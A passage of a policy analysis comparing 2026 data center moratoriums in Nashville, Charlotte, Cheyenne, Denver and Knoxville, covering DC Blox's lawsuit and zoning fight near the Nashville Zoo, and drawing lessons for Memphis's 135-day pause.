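Charlotte's staff raised the extension 52 days before the deadline. On the same schedule, Memphis would consider an extension on 12 January 2027, five days after the mayor's working group is due to finish.

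### Nashville passed its rules first

The Nashville dispute was about two projects. In May 2026, Fisk University announced plans for a data center on its North Nashville campus, which drew some opposition. Then residents learned that Atlanta-based DC Blox wanted to build one beside the Nashville Zoo. The zoo feared for its animals, and more than half a million people signed a petition against the project, according to the Nashville Banner's *DC Blox sues Metro over new regulations delaying data center*.

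*Nashville Authorizes Eminent Domain for DC BLOX Site Near Zoo* (Bavto, 2026) described the building as a single-story data center of 69,200 square feet with a capacity of 10 megawatts, about 3% of Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 1 in Memphis.

On 21 July the Metro Council, which governs Nashville and the surrounding county, voted unanimously to pause all data center permits until 1 December. It passed permanent rules at the same meeting, the Nashville Scene reported, so Nashville did not need the pause to write its first rules. The pause probably gave staff time to prepare for applications under them, and it kept DC Blox's permits on hold.

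The trade site btw.media listed the main rules:

- No data center may exceed 500,000 square feet.
- Smaller ones need a special exception, which requires a public hearing.
- New data centers generally have to go on heavy industrial land, at least half a mile from homes, schools, parks and other sensitive places.
- Cooling systems must be closed-loop, meaning that they recirculate their water.
- The rules restrict gas turbines and other on-site generators that pollute the air, but allow renewable power.

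Nashville's restriction on turbines is the most useful precedent for Memphis because the council imposed it through land-use rules rather than air permits. The half-mile buffer would have helped less because Boxtown is more than half a mile from Colossus 1.

### DC Blox's lawsuit

DC Blox sued in federal court on 11 August, three weeks after the council voted. It called the moratorium a "targeted attack" and asked the court to block the new ordinances, declare them unlawful and award damages.

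DC Blox argued that it had a vested right to build. Axios' *DC Blox sues over Metro's data center moratorium* (2026) reported its claim that a data center was an acceptable use of the land when it applied for permits, and that the city's zoning administrator had ruled so. DC Blox also said that Asurion, a technology and insurance company that had previously leased the property, had run a data center there.

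DC Blox's other main claim was that the city treated it unequally. It said the city held up its demolition, grading and building permits while continuing to process another data center's application. The company also quoted critical statements by Mayor Freddie O'Connell and council member Courtney Johnston, whose district includes the zoo. According to the complaint, Wally Dietz, then the city's legal director, said in a phone call on 12 June that the city would do whatever it could to keep the project from being built.

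A company that says a city singled it out generally has to show that the city treated a similar owner better without a rational reason, so the other data center was important evidence. The city could answer that the two sites were not alike, since DC Blox's was next to a zoo.

On 7 October the judge dismissed the suit without prejudice, which left the company free to refile. One reason was that DC Blox had been inconsistent about what kind of property interest it was claiming, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*. The timing of the purchase may have contributed to this, because DC Blox paid $23 million for the land in late July and may not yet have owned it when the council voted on 21 July. If it bought the land knowing about the new rules, it would also struggle to argue that it reasonably expected to build under the old ones.

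Reports differ on how much of DC Blox's suit the judge dismissed. *DC Blox Lawsuit Thrown Out By Judge, Preliminary Injunction Denied* (Byrom, 2026), a short item for a Nashville radio station, reported that the judge dismissed three of nine claims and gave the company 21 days to explain those three more clearly. *Federal Judge Dismisses DC BLOX Lawsuit Against Metro* (Akers) said the court had "largely dismissed" the case. Three may be the number of claims the company could rewrite, rather than the number dismissed.

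The judge also refused a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped the city from enforcing the pause while the case continued. This refusal affected the project's schedule more than the dismissal did. The first ruling took 57 days, and the pause ended 55 days later. In Memphis, too, a developer could still seek damages after a pause of this length, but it would probably have to wait out the whole pause unless it won an injunction quickly.

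It is unclear whether DC Blox filed an amended complaint by the 28 October deadline. The Nashville Focal's *Nashville Data Center Moratorium Lifts as Court and Zoning Hearings Converge* (2026) reported that a federal judge would hear the company's "appeal" on 1 December. An appeal would normally go to a panel of judges at the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Tennessee, so a hearing before a single judge was more likely about a revised complaint or a request to reconsider. Either would mean that the company was still pursuing the case.

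### The plan to take the land

On 4 August, a week before the suit, the council voted 27-5 to let the city acquire the site by negotiating a price or, if that failed, using eminent domain to force a sale. Bavto warned of a long and expensive process in which DC Blox could argue in court that taking the land served no real public purpose.

As a compromise, DC Blox offered to divide the 23-acre property, build on one part and let the zoo acquire the rest. The zoo would have gained land but still had a data center next door, which was its original complaint.

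Eminent domain was at least affordable in Nashville because nobody had built anything on the property yet. The city would have had to pay roughly the market value of the property, which DC Blox had just bought for $23 million. That is far less than the $700 million that Tom's Hardware's *Nashville attempts to block controversial data center near zoo with eminent domain* gave for the planned installation. Memphis has no comparable option for SpaceXAI's existing sites, which cost billions of dollars to build.

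### What happened when Nashville's pause ended

When the pause ended on 1 December, developers could apply again, but only under the rules passed in July. If Memphis's pause lapsed before the city had new rules, developers would be able to apply under the old code.

DC Blox wanted an exception because it had applied before the rules existed, and the zoning administrator, Joel Hargis, agreed. In a letter of 10 November, he wrote that he had first classified the project as an office, after early discussions in March. He changed that to a warehouse on 17 July, after he received floor plans showing a building that was mostly "warehouse storage for computers." The zoning allowed both uses. The council passed its rules on 21 July, and Hargis said he would have classified the project as a data center if they had been in force.

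Southaven had similarly treated a planned SpaceXAI data center as a storage warehouse. If a code has no category for data centers, staff have to classify them under one written for something else, and the council may have no say.

Johnston and the zoo each appealed to the city's Board of Zoning Appeals. Johnston argued that an incomplete application should not protect a project. Under the administrator's reasoning, she said, developers "could draw a snowman on a piece of paper" and claim a vested right. DC Blox's lawyer, Doug Sloan, said a right vests "at the time of the application." Bill Herbert, the zoo's lawyer, replied that building permits vest only when the city issues them.

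The board ruled unanimously on 3 December that DC Blox had not established vested rights, according to *Metro Zoning Board Rejects DC BLOX Data Center Near Nashville Zoo* (The Nashville Focal, 2026). *Nashville Zoo gets zoning victory in fight against proposed data center* (Montesinos, 2026) also reported that the company could not proceed under the old rules. The new rules bar large data centers within half a mile of a zoo, so the ruling blocks the project for now and gives the city less reason to buy the land.

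This result is more favorable to cities than I would expect under Tennessee's 2025 vesting law, which says rights begin when an application is submitted. The board may have accepted Johnston's point about incomplete applications, which is compatible with the law. Herbert's argument that rights vest when a permit is issued is much harder to reconcile with it.

Memphis should not rely on the ruling yet, because a Nashville zoning board has no authority in Memphis and DC Blox can appeal in court, according to Elliott's *Data center planned for Nashville Zoo area faces setback*. A court decision on what counts as a complete application would be far more useful, because developers in Memphis may have filed before the October votes.

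### Cheyenne's rejection

On 26 May, Cheyenne's council voted 9-1 against a 12-month moratorium after nearly four hours of testimony. Speakers were about evenly split on the proposal.

Construction workers made up much of the opposition. Matthew Miles, a pipefitter, said members of his union had been working in another state, away from their families, until they could come home to work on Meta's data center project. Marcie Kindred, who represented Wyoming's labor federation, said a pause would put workers "back out on the road" within months. She added that opposing the moratorium did not mean endorsing AI broadly. Some speakers had permanent jobs in the industry, including a Microsoft employee who had left Cheyenne because he saw no future there and came back for the work.

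Supporters said the workers did not represent the city. One resident claimed that the opponents were "literally being paid" to attend, which the Microsoft employee denied. The same resident said a proposed camp for 5,600 workers showed that many of the jobs would go to people who would leave when construction ended. Other residents complained that they could not get basic information about what was coming. Michelle Cobb, who works in construction and said she had profited from data centers, supported a pause because of this lack of information.

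Jimmy Chiro, a council candidate, argued that a pause would not stop the workers' current jobs. He was probably right if the ordinance exempted approved projects, as most do. But construction workers depend on one project following another, so a year without new approvals could leave them without work later.

Mark Moody, who wrote the ordinance and cast the only yes vote, said he was not against data centers but asked whether the city could fit 40 to 70 of them and still have room to grow. Another council member, Mark Rinne, asked why the city should pay for a study when it already had 14 years of experience with data centers.

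Rinne's argument would be weaker in Memphis, where the first Colossus opened in 2024 and residents still lack reliable measurements of how its turbines affected the air. In Cheyenne, workers filled much of the room to oppose a pause, while the crowd in Memphis came to support one and the most prominent opponent was the chamber of commerce.

Denver also had a long history with data centers, with roughly 50 already in the area, but its council reached a different conclusion from Cheyenne's. One week earlier, it had voted unanimously for a one-year freeze. Residents in both cities had complained about water, noise and strain on infrastructure.

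### How the pauses compare

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| City | Length | Council vote | Projects it leaves alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birmingham | Six months | Adopted; count unknown | Unknown, but expansions are covered | City drafted permanent rules |
| Charlotte | 150 days, extended to a maximum of 497 | Adopted 8 June, extended 26 October; counts unknown | Those approved before 8 June | Extended |
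| Cheyenne | 12 months proposed | Rejected 9-1, 26 May | None needed | No pause |
| Denver | One year from 21 May | Unanimous, 19 May | Unknown | Due to run until May 2027 |
| Knoxville | One year | Adopted in July; count unknown | No projects were pending | Due to run until July 2027 |
| Memphis | 135 days | 7-5, 20 October | Those that already have permits | Due to run through 5 March 2027 |
| Nashville | 133 days | Unanimous, 21 July | Data centers already operating | Expired; rules already in force |

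### Whether a short pause is long enough

Charlotte's pause is the closest comparison to Memphis's, and its 150 days were not enough to pass new rules. Nashville's pause was nearly the same length as Memphis's, but it doesn't show whether that is enough time, because the rules passed on the day it began. Denver and Knoxville gave themselves a year and have months left. One failed attempt is weak evidence that 135 days is too short, but earlier code changes in Memphis were also slow.

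Nashville shows that a council can pass rules quickly. Its vote came no more than three months after Fisk announced its project, although work on the rules may have begun earlier. Unlike Memphis, Nashville had a unanimous council and did not need a separate county commission to agree.

Memphis could still write its rules in stages, as Nashville did. On 1 December, more than four months after passing its main rules, Nashville's Metro Council advanced a bill that would require data centers to plan for their eventual closure, according to The Nashville Focal. Memphis could adopt a special permit requirement and a minimum distance from homes by March, and add the more difficult rules on water and noise later. The first rules would keep the next developer from building without case-by-case approval.

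### Whether existing projects escape

Approved projects usually continue during a pause. Charlotte told residents to expect construction on projects it had approved, and Nashville's rules did not affect data centers in operation. Memphis's decision to leave Colossus 2 alone was therefore normal. A city that wants a pause to cover every project has to act before developers arrive, as Knoxville did.

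Projects with applications but no approval are harder cases. If DC Blox's account is right, Nashville froze one of these and kept processing another. That gave the company its best argument that it was treated unequally. Memphis can reduce the risk of a similar claim by treating every application filed before 20 October the same way and giving its reason in writing.

### Whether developers sue or leave

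Some developers sue over pauses, as DC Blox did. RCM Hill sued a Texas county in federal court on 27 May, arguing that the county's moratorium "exceeded its lawful powers," Goldenstein reported for the Texas Tribune. The company said it had contracts to buy more than 800 acres and that the moratorium threatened its ability to meet the state's standards for requesting a grid connection. Even a short delay could therefore hurt a developer if it caused a missed deadline. The county later turned to a checklist for developers, and it was unclear whether the company would continue the suit. The case is a poor guide to Memphis because Texas counties have much weaker land-use powers than Tennessee cities.

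Both companies had committed money to a particular site. The most likely plaintiff in Memphis would therefore be a company that had bought industrial land in the city but had not yet received a permit, rather than SpaceXAI.

A separate Nashville case suggests that open-ended delay carries more legal risk than a pause with a fixed end. On 14 August the Sixth Circuit revived a developer's suit over a building permit that Nashville had put on hold for four years, according to the Pacific Legal Foundation (2026), whose lawyers represent the developer. The court sent the case back without ruling that the city had to pay. Memphis's 135-day pause is much shorter, but repeated extensions without progress on the rules would make it more like Nashville's delay.

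Evidence that pauses drive developers away is even weaker. The workers in Cheyenne predicted that companies would go elsewhere, as the Memphis chamber did in August, but Cheyenne never imposed a pause, so the prediction wasn't tested there. DC Blox stayed to fight, perhaps because it had already bought the land. A company that quietly drops a city from its list of possible sites would not appear in court records or council minutes.

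Companies could often leave a city easily. Middle Tennessee already has at least two dozen data centers, including Meta's 900-acre site in Gallatin, outside Nashville's jurisdiction. SpaceXAI expanded into Southaven, Mississippi, before Memphis had any pause, so a company's move across the state line in 2027 would not by itself prove that the pause caused the move.
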